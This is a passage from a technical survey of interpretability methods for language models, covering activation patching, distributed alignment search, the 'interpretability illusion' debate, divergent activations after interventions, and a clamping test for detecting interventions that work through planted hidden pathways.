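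In GPT-2 small, patching one of the three copying heads into the altered run raised the preference for the right name by 2.575, more than patching any other head. Corrupting the same head in the clean run lowered the preference by only 0.294, which ranked it twelfth. The difference between the two effects, an interaction of −2.281, arose because other heads in the clean run already supported the right name. The function s + b − sb behaves the same way. If s and b are both 1 in the clean run and 0 in the altered run, switching s alone changes the output by 1 in the altered run and by 0 in the clean run.

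For smooth networks, Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that

$$\text{interaction} = \delta_M^\top\,\bar{H}\,\delta_B$$

where δ_M is the difference between the component's two outputs, δ_B is the difference in everything that bypasses the component, and H̄ is an average of the second derivatives of the later computation. The interaction is zero if the later computation is affine, meaning linear apart from an added constant. Otherwise it tends to grow with the distance between the two activations, and for six heads it grew roughly in proportion. The same algebra covers patching along one direction, with δ_M as the edit.

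The problem is therefore smaller when the prompts are similar. When the two prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, the two ways of patching ranked GPT-2 small's heads almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.996. When the altered prompts in the "Mary and John" task used three distinct names, the correlation was 0.509. On a task about choosing a later year, it was only 0.10 in GPT-2 XL.

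But similar prompts can also hide what a component does. Four heads help GPT-2 small detect that a name has already appeared. If the altered prompt only swaps the two names, it still contains a repeated name, so these heads no longer rank among the 26 most important by the usual measure. The documented circuit for this task has 26 heads, including all four.

A group of components can even reverse its effect when other components are removed. In GPT-2 small, removing all 144 attention heads lowered the model's preference for the right name by 3.68, while removing only the 26 in the circuit lowered it by 4.75. Removing the other 118 heads lowered the preference by 1.44 when the circuit was intact, but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit was already gone.

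### Why linear analysis works as often as it does

*Why Linear Interpretability Works* argues that the many linear steps in a transformer force features into linear form. Suppose a later step reads a feature from an activation h as a weighted sum w·h. Any two activations with the same reading differ only at right angles to w, so only the component of h along w affects the step's output, and w is the same in every context. Attention heads read values this way when they copy information between tokens, and the unembedding reads the final state this way.

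In one test, a two-layer transformer learned to divide numbers modulo 97 with a small nonlinear network in place of the unembedding. It reached about 95% accuracy, while a linear probe on the same activations reached only about 20%. In some other runs, the transformer arranged the numbers in a circle, and the linear probe succeeded in exactly those runs. The nonlinear output stage therefore allowed the transformer to learn a linear code but did not require it to.

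In this argument, a feature is something that a linear step can decode, so the argument does not apply to whatever an MLP's nonlinear functions extract, or to attention weights, which depend on products of queries and keys. It also relies on the final scores being a linear function of the last activation, which leaves out the normalization that entropy neurons work through. The direction it guarantees is w, a filter that may not match the feature's pattern.

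### The trouble with unrestricted nonlinear maps

Using more flexible maps to catch what linear ones miss can cause problems, as *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows. The paper is about causal abstraction, which tests whether a network carries out a proposed algorithm. For the "Mary and John" task, the algorithm might first work out which of the two names comes second-to-last and which comes last, store that order as a variable, and then choose the name to output. If the network works this way, copying the part of its activation that holds the variable from one run to another should change its answer as the algorithm predicts.

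A common method, distributed alignment search, trains a map that rewrites the activation in new coordinates and assigns some of them to the variable. The map is usually a rotation, so each new coordinate is a direction in activation space. Sutter and colleagues prove that if the map can be any reversible function, a perfect match exists between any algorithm for a task and any network that meets five conditions:

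- The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
- Every layer gives different inputs different activations.
- At every layer, some activation produces each possible output.
- The network has room to compute the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, the second condition makes it possible for the map to work like a lookup table, identifying each input from its activation and writing the algorithm's variable into the chosen coordinates. The third condition makes it possible for the map to convert the result of a swap into an activation that produces the required answer. The match then reflects information about the task and the network that is built into the map. Sutter and colleagues note that the second and third conditions can fail in some settings.

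In their experiments, perfect matches appeared even without the last condition. Flexible maps reached 100% accuracy on the name task in language models with random weights, which cannot do the task. In a 410-million-parameter model that began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, an eight-layer map matched almost perfectly at every stage of training. Linear maps did so only once the model was fully trained, and their accuracy rose roughly in line with the model's own.

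Testing on new cases exposes some false matches. The nonlinear maps had low accuracy when the test prompts used names missing from their training data. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that a map learned from some examples will work on others.

Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps when there is reason to believe that the network encodes the feature linearly. Otherwise, researchers have to trade accuracy against complexity, and Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to do so. But their linear maps sometimes matched the algorithm more often than the network solved the task, which suggests that even a linear map can learn part of the task itself.

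## Can patching a subspace create an effect the model does not normally have?

Patching along a single direction can change a model's output even if the model does not normally use that direction to produce it. Makelov and colleagues explain how this happens and call it an interpretability illusion, because the patched model behaves as if the researcher had found where it stores a concept.

If Δ is the source activation minus the base activation, patching along a unit vector v adds (v·Δ)v to the base activation. This can change the output only if the two activations differ along v and the rest of the network responds to movement along v. A direction that the model uses has both properties, but a direction can also have both by combining two unrelated parts, one along which the activations differ and one to which the rest of the network responds.

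Let d be a unit vector along which the activation varies with the concept, but which no later step responds to. Let m be a unit vector orthogonal to d. The two activations have the same component along m, but changing that component would change the output. Makelov and colleagues call d disconnected and m dormant. Patching along d has no effect because the next step discards the change, and patching along m has no effect because the two activations already match along it.

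Now patch along v = (d + m)/√2. Since m·Δ is zero, v·Δ equals (d·Δ)/√2, and the patch adds

$$(v\cdot\Delta)\,v = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(d\cdot\Delta)\,(d + m)$$

If the next step multiplies the activation by a matrix W, the part along d disappears and the output of that step changes by ½(d·Δ)Wm. The patch has used the difference between the prompts along d to move the activation along m, which does not happen on ordinary inputs. The effect is largest when v contains equal amounts of d and m, because for v = cos α d + sin α m, the movement along m is (d·Δ) cos α sin α, which peaks at 45 degrees.

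### A network with three hidden numbers

The paper's example network multiplies an input number x by w₁ = (1, 0, 1) to get three hidden numbers, then takes their dot product with w₂ = (0, 2, 1):

$$h = (x,\,0,\,x), \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3 = x$$

The first coordinate is disconnected, the second is dormant, and the third carries x to the output. The table gives the results of patching from a source run with x = 5 into a base run with x = 1.

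| What the patch copies | Hidden numbers afterward | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First coordinate | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second coordinate | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First and second coordinates | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third coordinate | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Position along (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

In the last row, the source is at 5/√2 along the direction and the base is at 1/√2. The patch closes this gap of 4/√2 by adding 2 to each of the first two coordinates, and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This is the expected answer, even though the third coordinate, which normally carries it, stays at 1.

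The direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 lies in the plane of the first two coordinates, yet copying both of those coordinates has no effect. Copying both sets the second coordinate to its source value, 0, while patching only the direction raises it to 2. No input produces the resulting hidden numbers, (3, 2, 1), because the second is always zero and the other two are always equal. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) calls activations divergent when interventions push them away from the natural ones.

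### The name task in GPT-2 small

Makelov and colleagues then looked for a direction of this kind in GPT-2 small, using the "Mary and John" prompts. Earlier research had found four attention heads in layers 7 and 8 that signal whether the repeated name came first or second. These heads write the signal to the residual stream, where the copying heads read it. The layer 8 MLP sits between the two groups of heads, but the earlier research found that it contributed little to the task.

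The experimenters used distributed alignment search to train one direction in the hidden layer of that MLP and another in the residual stream after layer 8, both at the last token. They trained each direction so that patching it would make the model answer as if the names were in the source prompt's order. The test prompts used new names, objects, places and wording.

The main measure is the percentage by which a patch reduces the difference between the right name's score and the wrong name's score. Without a patch, this difference averages about 3.3, which means odds of about 27 to 1 for the right name. A second measure, interchange accuracy, is how often the patched model predicts the wrong name, which is the one the source prompt's order requires.

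They split the MLP direction into a part in the null space of the down-projection and a part in its row space. For the residual direction, the row-space part is the part that the three main copying heads can read.

| Patch | Reduction in preference for the right name | Interchange accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP hidden layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Trained MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Its row-space part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
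| Its null-space part | 0% | 0.0% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Trained residual direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its row-space part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Its null-space part | 13.9% | 0.4% |

Copying the whole hidden layer made the model slightly more confident in the right name, but copying one direction within that layer removed almost half of the model's preference for that name. Most of this effect disappeared when the patch left out the direction's null-space part, which cannot affect the output by itself. A direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect when its null-space part was left out.

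The MLP direction's null-space part had a length of about 0.65 and its row-space part about 0.75, close to the equal split that the derivation predicts. A random direction would have a null-space part of about 0.87, because the null space takes up three quarters of the hidden layer's dimensions. A large null-space part is therefore normal, and the evidence for the illusion is that the patch's effect depends on it. If the output responds linearly, differences along the row-space part account for only about 0.75² × 13.5 ≈ 8 of the 46.7 points, and differences in the null space account for the other 39.

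The MLP's output also changed as the derivation predicts. Normally, its output along the direction that most affects the copying heads' attention barely depends on the order of the names. After the patch, it depended strongly on the order, and in the opposite sense.

The residual direction passed two further checks. Its cosine with the direction that most affects the copying heads' attention was 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random vectors. Output along the residual direction depended on the order of the names only in the heads already known to write that signal.

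Patching more directions did not avoid the problem. Patching a trained 100-dimensional subspace of the MLP's hidden layer reduced the preference by 62%. Makelov and colleagues split each of its 100 vectors into a row-space part and a null-space part, and patched the larger subspace that all 200 parts span. The reduction fell to 17%, just as copying both of the first two coordinates in the small network undoes the effect of copying their sum. In the residual stream, splitting the vectors in the same way left the effect about as large as before (190% and 200%).

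### Why training finds such directions

Makelov and colleagues expect these directions in most MLPs that lie between two communicating parts of a model. The down-projection can write in any direction of the residual stream, so some combination of hidden neurons, the dormant part, could write the signal even if the layer never does. The MLP also reads the residual stream, so its hidden neurons vary with the signal. Makelov and colleagues found that this variation largely remains after the nonlinear function, including in the down-projection's null space, where it provides the disconnected part.

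Neither part depends on what the layer has learned. The paper tested this by training a direction on an MLP with random weights, scaled to give outputs of the usual size, and adding the change caused by the patch to the real layer's output. This reduced the model's preference for the right name even more than the direction in the trained layer did. The paper demonstrates the illusion on only two tasks, though, so its claim that the illusion is common rests on this argument rather than on a survey of models.

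*Whose Effect Is It?* explains why training tends to pick such directions. If w is the gradient of the output with respect to the activation, patching along a unit vector v changes the output by about (w·v)(v·Δ). Added up over a full set of perpendicular directions, these effects equal w·Δ, the effect of patching the whole activation. One direction can therefore exceed the whole if the others push the output back. The largest effect that any one direction can have is

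$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(w\cdot\Delta + \|w\|\,\|\Delta\|\right)$$

If a component carries none of the signal to the output, w·Δ is zero, but this maximum is still positive unless w or Δ is itself zero. In the network with three hidden numbers, patching the whole hidden layer gives 5, while patching along the best single direction gives about 9.3.

Training that always rewards a larger effect moves the direction toward this maximum. The name-task experiment trained its directions this way, by maximizing the difference between two scores. Even patching the residual direction reduced the preference by 17 points more than patching the whole stream did, so the model's ordinary processing of the prompts does not account for all of the direction's effect. *Whose Effect Is It?* compared training objectives on the activation just before the output in 14 models. Directions trained with the usual objective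 had much larger effects than the whole activation, while directions trained to match the whole activation's effect came close to it.

### Changing facts

The second task was factual recall in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Makelov and colleagues took 40 pairs of facts of the same kind, such as the cities of two landmarks. For each pair, they trained a direction in an MLP's hidden layer so that patching it at the last token of one subject would make the model give the other subject's answer. The patches very often changed the answer. Patching only the row-space part of the direction did not, and patching the whole hidden layer barely affected the scores of the two answers.

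These patches are closely related to a way of editing facts by changing a model's weights. ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), a method by Meng and colleagues, changes an MLP's down-projection W to

$$W' = W + a\,b^\top$$

where a and b are vectors. Let u be the base activation. For any patch along v, one can choose a = (v·Δ)Wv and any b with b·u = 1. Then

$$W'u = Wu + a = W\big(u + (v\cdot\Delta)\,v\big)$$

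The edited matrix therefore gives the same output for the unpatched activation as the original matrix gives for the patched one. In the network with three hidden numbers, such an edit could replace w₂ = (0, 2, 1) with (4, 2, 1). The network would then output 5 for the input 1 by using the first coordinate, which previously had no effect on its output. An edit applies at every token and a patch at only one, but the two had nearly the same effect on GPT-2 XL's answers.

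The relation also holds approximately in reverse. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, ROME's edits were close to interventions on a single direction. Without their null-space parts, these interventions all scored below 0.001 on a scale where 1 means that the model is certain of the new answer.

Hase and colleagues had found that such editing works whether or not the edited layer seems to store the fact, and a hidden pathway would explain why. An editing method is supposed to change the model, so it can legitimately use a hidden pathway, but a successful edit doesn't show that the layer stored the fact.

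### Is it an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who created distributed alignment search, dispute this interpretation in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They agree that directions of this kind are common in MLPs but regard them as facts about how networks arrange information. Atticus Geiger is also an author of the version of Makelov and colleagues' paper published in 2024 at ICLR, a machine learning conference.

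Wu and colleagues mainly argue that activations naturally vary in null directions. The earlier part of a network determines how its activations vary, and nothing keeps that variation out of directions that the next matrix discards. In the network with three hidden numbers, x moves the activation along (1, 0, 1), which is partly in the null space of w₂. They conclude that a direction can describe a concept faithfully and still have a large null-space part. They also argue that the row-space test would reject a direction that everyone considers good.

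The reply interprets an interchange accuracy of 4.2% as a failure to find any relevant structure. For comparison, unpatched GPT-2 small gets 91.6% of these prompts right, and another study by the same researchers found interchange accuracies of around 85%. The reply also notes that a patch can reduce a preference by a large percentage without changing any answer. For example, lowering the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 halves the preference. The reply's rerun gave similar accuracies, about 70% for the residual stream and 4% for the MLP, so the two sides disagree about how to interpret the results.

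Makelov and colleagues anticipated this objection. Four heads write the name-order signal and mainly three others read it, so changing one component should rarely reverse the answer. At the average preference, a reduction of 46.7% lowers the odds for the right name from 27:1 to about 6:1, and three components with that effect would together reverse the answer. This is a good reason to take the score seriously. Still, a researcher who looked only at interchange accuracy would probably have dismissed the MLP direction.

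Wu and colleagues go too far when they infer from the low interchange accuracy that the MLP's activations contain hardly any information about name order. Interchange accuracy measures whether a patch controls the answer, not whether the activations contain that information. In the original experiment, prompts with the two name orders separated clearly along the null-space part of the MLP direction, so a probe could read the order there.

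Their criticism of the factual-recall experiment is stronger. Each direction was fitted to one pair of facts and tested on the same pair, so it may only produce one particular answer. The experiment therefore provides no evidence of a general direction, such as one for the city a landmark is in. It does show that a patch can change an answer through a hidden pathway, because the effect disappeared without the null-space part.

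### Checking the reply's arithmetic

To show that the row-space test rejects a good direction, Wu and colleagues apply it to the third coordinate of the small network, (0, 0, 1). This direction has row-space part r = (0, 0.4, 0.2) and null-space part (0, −0.4, 0.8). They again patch from x = 5 into x = 1, where Δ = (4, 0, 4). Since r·Δ = 0.8, they add 0.8r = (0, 0.32, 0.16) to the activation, which raises the output from 1 to 1.8. Patching the third coordinate itself raises it to 5, so the row-space part seems to account for only a fifth of the effect.

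The patch formula requires a vector of length one, but r has a length of about 0.45. The unit vector along r is (0, 2, 1)/√5, and its dot product with Δ is 4/√5. The correct patch therefore adds (0, 1.6, 0.8) and gives the hidden numbers (1, 1.6, 1.8). The output is 2 × 1.6 + 1.8 = 5, the same as for the third coordinate, so the good direction passes the test. Using unit vectors thus removes the gap. A footnote in the reply notes that the original code uses unit vectors, but incorrectly states that this would make the gap larger.

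The direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 passes as well. The network has a single output, so its row space is the line through w₂ = (0, 2, 1). Any direction that affects the output has its row-space part on this line, and patching along the line copies everything the output depends on.

| Direction | Output after patching the row-space part, without rescaling | Output with a unit vector |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1) | 1.8 | 5 |
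| (1, 1, 0)/√2 | 2.6 | 5 |

Without rescaling, the output is 1 + 4‖r‖², which depends only on how much of the direction lies in the row space. By this measure, the supposedly illusory direction even looks better than the good one. With unit vectors, the test does not distinguish the two directions, so this network cannot settle the dispute.

Adding a second output equal to h₂ would make the test informative. The row space would then be the plane of the second and third coordinates. The direction (0, 0, 1) lies in that plane, and patching along it gives the outputs (5, 0), the same as the input 5 produces. The row-space part of (1, 1, 0)/√2 points along the second coordinate, which is the same for both inputs, so patching along it leaves the outputs at (1, 0). The down-projection in GPT-2 small has 768 outputs, so the test can distinguish directions there.

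Natural variation in the null space does not by itself make a direction fail. Suppose v points along the whole difference between two activations, so that Δ = δv for some number δ, and let r be the row-space part of v. Patching along the unit vector r/‖r‖ adds δr. Since Wr = Wv, this changes the next step's output by δWv, the same change as patching along v. If v captures only part of the difference, the two effects may differ, so the reply's concern remains reasonable for such directions.

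### Does the answer depend on the choice of coordinates?

Makelov and colleagues themselves state that the labels in the small network are artificial. They give another set of perpendicular axes for the same three-dimensional space, in which the roles are reversed.

| Axis | Change in position when x rises by 1 | Change in output per unit moved | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 0 | disconnected |
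| (0, 1, 0) | 0 | 2 | dormant |
| (0, 0, 1) | 1 | 1 | carries x |
| (1, 1, 0)/√2 | 0.71 | 1.41 | carries x |
| (−1, 1, −2)/√6 | −1.22 | 0 | disconnected |
| (−1, 1, 1)/√3 | 0 | 1.73 | dormant |

The first three axes are the original ones, and the last three are the new ones. In the new coordinates, (1, 1, 0)/√2 carries the signal, and the old third coordinate is a mixture of a disconnected direction and a dormant one. There is no mathematical reason in the network to prefer one set of axes over the other.

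Wu and colleagues describe the network in a related way, as computing x − x + x. The direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 contributes x, the direction (−1, 1, 0)/√2 contributes −x, and the third coordinate contributes another x. By analogy, the MLP in GPT-2 small might contain two real signals about name order that normally cancel, and the patch might change only one of them.

*Whose Effect Is It?* gives a reason to doubt that the two canceling signals are separate mechanisms. In the small network, patching along (1, 1, 0)/√2 moves the second coordinate, although changing x never does. Also patching along (−1, 1, 0)/√2 moves it back by the same amount. The negative contribution therefore only reverses a change that the first patch introduced.

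Makelov and colleagues also think that real models differ from the small network because they have parts with distinct functions. In GPT-2 small, the third coordinate corresponds to the signal that bypasses the MLP through the residual stream, and the first two correspond to directions inside the MLP. The MLP direction would look natural only if one mixed the MLP's hidden neurons with the residual stream. Research on many tasks suggests that attention heads and MLPs do different kinds of work, so mixing them would probably make explanations less clear.

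They add that strong signals that almost exactly cancel are probably uncommon, although some attention heads are known to oppose others. It would also be surprising if every MLP between two communicating parts were involved in their task, since most components usually matter little for any one task. They admit that the field has no agreed definition of a true explanation, so these are arguments about plausibility. The experiment with random weights is the most persuasive evidence, because an untrained layer cannot have learned to store the order of names in two canceling signals.

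They advise training directions in the residual stream, where no information about the current token can bypass the patch, and checking more than the final output. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) follows the first part of this advice. Its method searches for subspaces that share little information with each other, instead of subspaces with a large patching effect. This removes the direct incentive to combine disconnected and dormant parts, but it does not prove that the model uses the resulting subspaces.

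Despite their disagreement, neither side treats a successful patch as enough evidence that a model ordinarily uses a direction. Makelov and colleagues reject that inference for the MLP direction. Wu and colleagues reject it for the factual-recall patches, which changed the model's answers but, in their view, explained nothing about how it recalls facts. Wu and colleagues would regard a well-supported example of the illusion as evidence of "latent causal structure", meaning something the network could do. Both positions are compatible with the narrower conclusion that changing the activation along a successfully patched direction can control the output under the conditions of the test.

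## Can an intervention that works by an unnatural route be recognized?

A successful patch may work through a hidden pathway, one that is inactive on ordinary inputs. Checking whether the edited activation resembles those that ordinary inputs produce is not a reliable way to detect such patches. Common interventions often fail this check harmlessly, and an edit can pass it and still work by an unnatural route.

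### Why patched activations leave the natural distribution

Suppose the natural activations for one class have two coordinates and fill a disc of radius r. Measured from the center, one activation lies at (r, 0) and another at (0, r), both on the edge. A patch that takes its first coordinate from the first activation and its second from the second gives (r, r). This point is r√2 from the center, about 41% farther than the edge.

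*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, by Grant, Han and colleagues, proves that the same thing can happen with any convex shape except a box whose sides are parallel to the coordinate axes. In such a box, every value of one coordinate can occur with every value of the others, whereas in a disc, a large value of one coordinate rules out a large value of the other.

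The theorem guarantees only that some swaps produce activations outside the natural distribution. If the natural activations fill the disc evenly and a researcher swaps coordinates between random pairs of them, about 9% of the results fall outside the disc.

Grant and colleagues also measured the shift in language models with the earth mover's distance, the average distance the points of one set must move to match another set. They tested three interventions: adding a difference between average activations, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions, and distributed alignment search (DAS). They used Llama-3-8B-Instruct for the first two and a 7-billion-parameter Llama-based model for the third. All three interventions produced activations that were further from the natural ones than a comparison set of natural activations was. Grant and colleagues stress that this does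 not by itself make the methods invalid.

### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Some departures from the natural distribution make no difference to the output. Let ψ be the rest of the network after the edited layer and X a set of activations. The behavioral null space is

$$\mathcal{N}(\psi, X) = \{\,v : \psi(x+v) = \psi(x) \text{ for all } x \in X\,\}$$

This extends the idea of a matrix's null space to a nonlinear network, and it depends on which activations X contains. In the earlier example of ReLU(h − 3), with h between −1 and 1, a push of 2 is in the behavioral null space and a push of 4 is not.

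The definition leaves out some harmless changes. Suppose the output depends only on whether a coordinate is positive, and the coordinate is 3 when some other feature is strong and 1 when it is weak. A patch that writes 1 while the other feature is strong creates a combination that never occurs naturally, but the output stays the same. Subtracting the same 2 from a natural value of 1 would give −1 and change the output, so this change is not in the behavioral null space of the full set.

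Divergence is pernicious when it activates a hidden pathway and so undermines the researcher's conclusion. Grant and colleagues give the example of a small network that adds up the outputs of three ReLU units and assigns an input to class A if the sum is positive. The patch adds the average class A activation minus the average class B activation.

| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
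| First example of A | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second example of A | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Either example of B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First example of B, patched | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second example of B, patched | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The patch moves both examples of B into class A. It moves the first example only through unit 3, which is inactive for every natural activation.

Grant and colleagues suggest projecting a patched activation onto the nearest mixture of natural class A activations. In the first case this removes the effect, which they take as confirmation that the divergence caused it. But the projection also removes the effect in the second case, where the patch works through unit 1, as the first example of A does. The projection moves both patched activations to the average of the two examples of A, which the network does not assign to class A. So an effect can disappear after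 projection even if it did not come from a hidden pathway.

A patch can also have effects that do not appear on the test prompts. In an extended version of the network, a separate context signal can produce a third class, C. With the published weights, the signal must exceed 1.25 to do so on natural activations, but only 0.75 after the first example of B is patched. A researcher who tests the patch only with weak context signals would not notice the change.

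Whether divergence is a problem depends on the claim. An intervention that works through a hidden pathway doesn't show that the model normally uses a direction, but it still shows that the direction can control the output. Even a change in the behavioral null space, which doesn't affect the output, can mislead a researcher studying the layers between the intervention and the output, because one layer may respond to the change and a later layer may cancel the response.

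### Training interventions to stay closer to natural activations

Grant and colleagues tried to reduce divergence by adding a term to the training objective of DAS. For each patch, they average natural activations from inputs that have the variable values the patched activation is supposed to have. The added term penalizes the distance and the angle between the patched activation ĥ and this average h*:

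$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\|\hat{h} - h^*\|^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\cos(\hat{h}, h^*)$$

In the 7-billion-parameter model, a small weight on this term reduced the divergence without lowering interchange accuracy.

They also tested a version of the term that applies only to the patched subspaces, using a small network that sorted artificial activations into ten classes. The earth mover's distance was 0.007 when they trained with this term alone and 0.032 when they trained on the network's answers. Interchange accuracy was above 99% in both cases. When they trained the subspace on closely spaced classes and tested it on widely spaced ones, or the reverse, the new term gave higher accuracy. Across 30 training runs, those with greater divergence tended to have lower accuracy on the unfamiliar classes (R² = 0.73).

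The penalty applies equally to harmless and pernicious divergence. Grant and colleagues say that it lowers the risk of hidden pathways but does not guarantee that there are none, and they leave open how to tell the two kinds of divergence apart.

### Planting pathways to know the true route

In an ordinary model, nobody knows which successful interventions work by the natural route. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, got around this by adding hidden pathways to four language models: GPT-2 small (124 million parameters), Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each pathway starts with a unit that computes

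$$a = \mathrm{ReLU}(u\cdot x - b)$$

where x is the input to a later MLP block and u is a chosen direction. The threshold b is slightly higher than the largest value of u·x on any benchmark prompt. The unit is therefore silent on all of these prompts, and the model's answers do not change. An intervention that pushes u·x above the threshold switches the unit on.

In one of the benchmark's two tasks, the model chooses between "is" and "are" after phrases such as "The keys near the cabinet". In the other, it chooses between "he" and "she" after phrases such as "The king from Paris said that". Each configuration has 24 planted units. Half respond to directions along which activations vary a lot. The other half respond to directions along which activations hardly vary, as in the illusion that Makelov and colleagues described. The pathways come in four families.

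| Family | What the pathway drives | What is unnatural about the result |
|---|---|---|
| Silent | new units | units that are normally off become active |
| Hijack | one existing neuron | the neuron can leave its usual range |
| Distributed | 64 existing neurons | the neurons can leave their usual ranges |
| In-range | 128 existing neurons, each held within its usual range | only the combination of values |

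Liu and Chen ran 1,405,500 interventions, including full patches, differences between averages at various strengths, and several kinds of DAS. To find which route each one used, they repeated it with the planted pathways switched off. If a successful intervention no longer gave the intended answer, it had worked by the wrong route.

### The clamping test

A researcher studying an ordinary model has no such switch. Liu and Chen therefore designed a test, Hidden-Pathway Contribution, that needs only the model and natural prompts:

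1. Run the natural prompts, group them by the model's answer, and record the usual range of every later MLP neuron for each answer. The range leaves out the most extreme 0.1% at either end.
2. Apply the intervention and note the answer and its margin, which is the difference between the scores of the two possible answers.
3. Apply the intervention again, but force every later neuron into its usual range for that answer. Do this layer by layer, so that each layer receives the corrected output of the one before.
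4. Divide the loss of margin by the typical margin on natural prompts, counting any gain as zero.

If the margin falls from 4 to 1 and the typical margin is 3, the result is 1. A change that doesn't affect later neurons scores zero, no matter how far it moves the activation.

In the network with three units, clamping gives the correct result in both cases. Unit 3 is always zero for class A, so clamping sets it to zero and the first example of B returns to class B. Unit 1 stays at 0.25, which is within its usual range, so the second example remains in class A. The test would not detect an activation with unit 1 at 0.25 and unit 2 at 0.5, because each value occurs naturally, even though the two never occur together.

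### Distance fails and clamping partly works

Liu and Chen scored each test by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong-route success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen right-route success. Guessing gives 0.5. On the he-or-she task, the distance from the edited activation to the nearest natural ones had an AUROC between 0.21 and 0.46, depending on the model and the family. A second measure, the distance from a local approximation of the natural distribution, gave the same range. Wrong-route successes were therefore usually closer to the natural activations than right-route successes were. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway can change the answer after a small edit, while the natural route often needs a larger one.

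For the silent, hijack and distributed families, clamping scored between 0.82 and 1.00 on every model and both tasks, averaged over configurations. When Liu and Chen pooled the interventions on GPT-2's he-or-she task, the scores were only 0.68 to 0.77. The silent family is also an easy case, because clamping those units does almost the same thing as switching the pathway off.

The in-range family is the harder test. The table gives scores for successful interventions only. In the last column, each layer's activation is first projected onto a local approximation of the natural activations for the same answer and then clamped.

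| Model and task | Distance to nearest natural activation | Clamping | Projection, then clamping |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, he or she | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| GPT-2, is or are | 0.37 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-1.4B, he or she | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Pythia-1.4B, is or are | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| Pythia-6.9B, he or she | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-6.9B, is or are | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, he or she | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
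| Qwen2.5-7B, is or are | 0.20 | 0.63 | 0.85 |

Projection helps in the three larger models because it can detect unusual combinations. But in Qwen2.5-7B, the score was 0.85 on the "is"/"are" task and no better than guessing on the "he"/"she" task. A researcher who doesn't already know the answer can't tell which of these results a new model and task will resemble.

### Optimization finds the planted routes

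On the he-or-she task, Liu and Chen trained DAS on models with planted silent, hijack or distributed pathways. In 81% to 100% of the cases where DAS succeeded, more than half of the margin came from the planted pathways.

The share was lower on the is-or-are task, where the natural signal is strong. It was at most 7% in GPT-2, 17–26% in Pythia-1.4B, 46–47% in Pythia-6.9B and 47–76% in Qwen2.5-7B.

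Liu and Chen also ran a restricted version of DAS that could not use the 32 directions with the highest variance or the direction that DAS finds in the unmodified model. If the real signal lies in those directions, the search should fail. In the he-or-she task, it still succeeded on 8% to 26% of examples, mostly through the planted pathways.

These pathways are strong by design. In the first three families, exceeding the threshold by one natural standard deviation shifts the score difference by about 3. The results therefore show what optimization does when an easy shortcut exists, not how often trained models contain one.

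In GPT-2, a penalty on unnatural activity in later layers steered the search away from planted pathways. The share of successes that depended on them fell from nearly all to under 5%, while the success rate on the he-or-she task fell from 94–98% to 87–89%. The penalty did not have this effect on restricted DAS. For the same three families, at least 92% of its remaining successes still depended on the planted pathways.

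### What the test finds in unmodified models

Liu and Chen then applied the clamping test to models without planted pathways. They flagged a successful intervention if clamping removed more than a typical natural margin. For full patches, ordinary DAS, and differences between averages, they flagged at most 0.8% of successes in GPT-2 and the Pythia models, and almost none in Qwen2.5-7B.

Restricted DAS gave more varied results. In Pythia-6.9B, with only the highest-variance direction and the usual DAS direction excluded, the test flagged none of its 2,232 successes across three tasks. The real signal probably extends beyond the excluded directions. In Qwen2.5-7B on the is-or-are task, the test flagged about 30% of successes (49 of 154 with one high-variance direction excluded and 47 of 155 with four excluded). All of the flagged cases came from edits at the last token and involved normally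 active neurons whose activations had left their usual range.

Liu and Chen call these cases candidates because later layers may react to the clamping itself, which would exaggerate the loss of margin. The 30% also depends on how the search is restricted. With 32 high-variance directions excluded, the test flagged only 2 of 55 successes.

A low rate of flagged cases is only limited evidence that unnatural routes are rare. In models with planted pathways, the same threshold caught 80% to 94% of wrong-route successes for the first three families, but at most 2.6% for in-range pathways. If an unmodified model contains routes that rely on unusual combinations of ordinary values, this check would miss nearly all of them. It also covers only MLP neurons at the last token, so it can miss routes through attention or other positions. In the two largest models, it examined only every other one of the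 later layers.

### Can a prompt produce a steered activation?

Another way to ask whether an edited activation is natural is to ask whether it is reachable, meaning that some prompt could produce it.

*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that almost surely no prompt reproduces a steered activation exactly. Prompts form a countable set, and each one produces a single activation at a given layer and position. Steering adds a vector from a continuous range, so the chance of landing exactly on another prompt's activation is zero. The proof covers random vectors and differences between average activations. A vector chosen to force a match at one token almost surely fails to match at the next.

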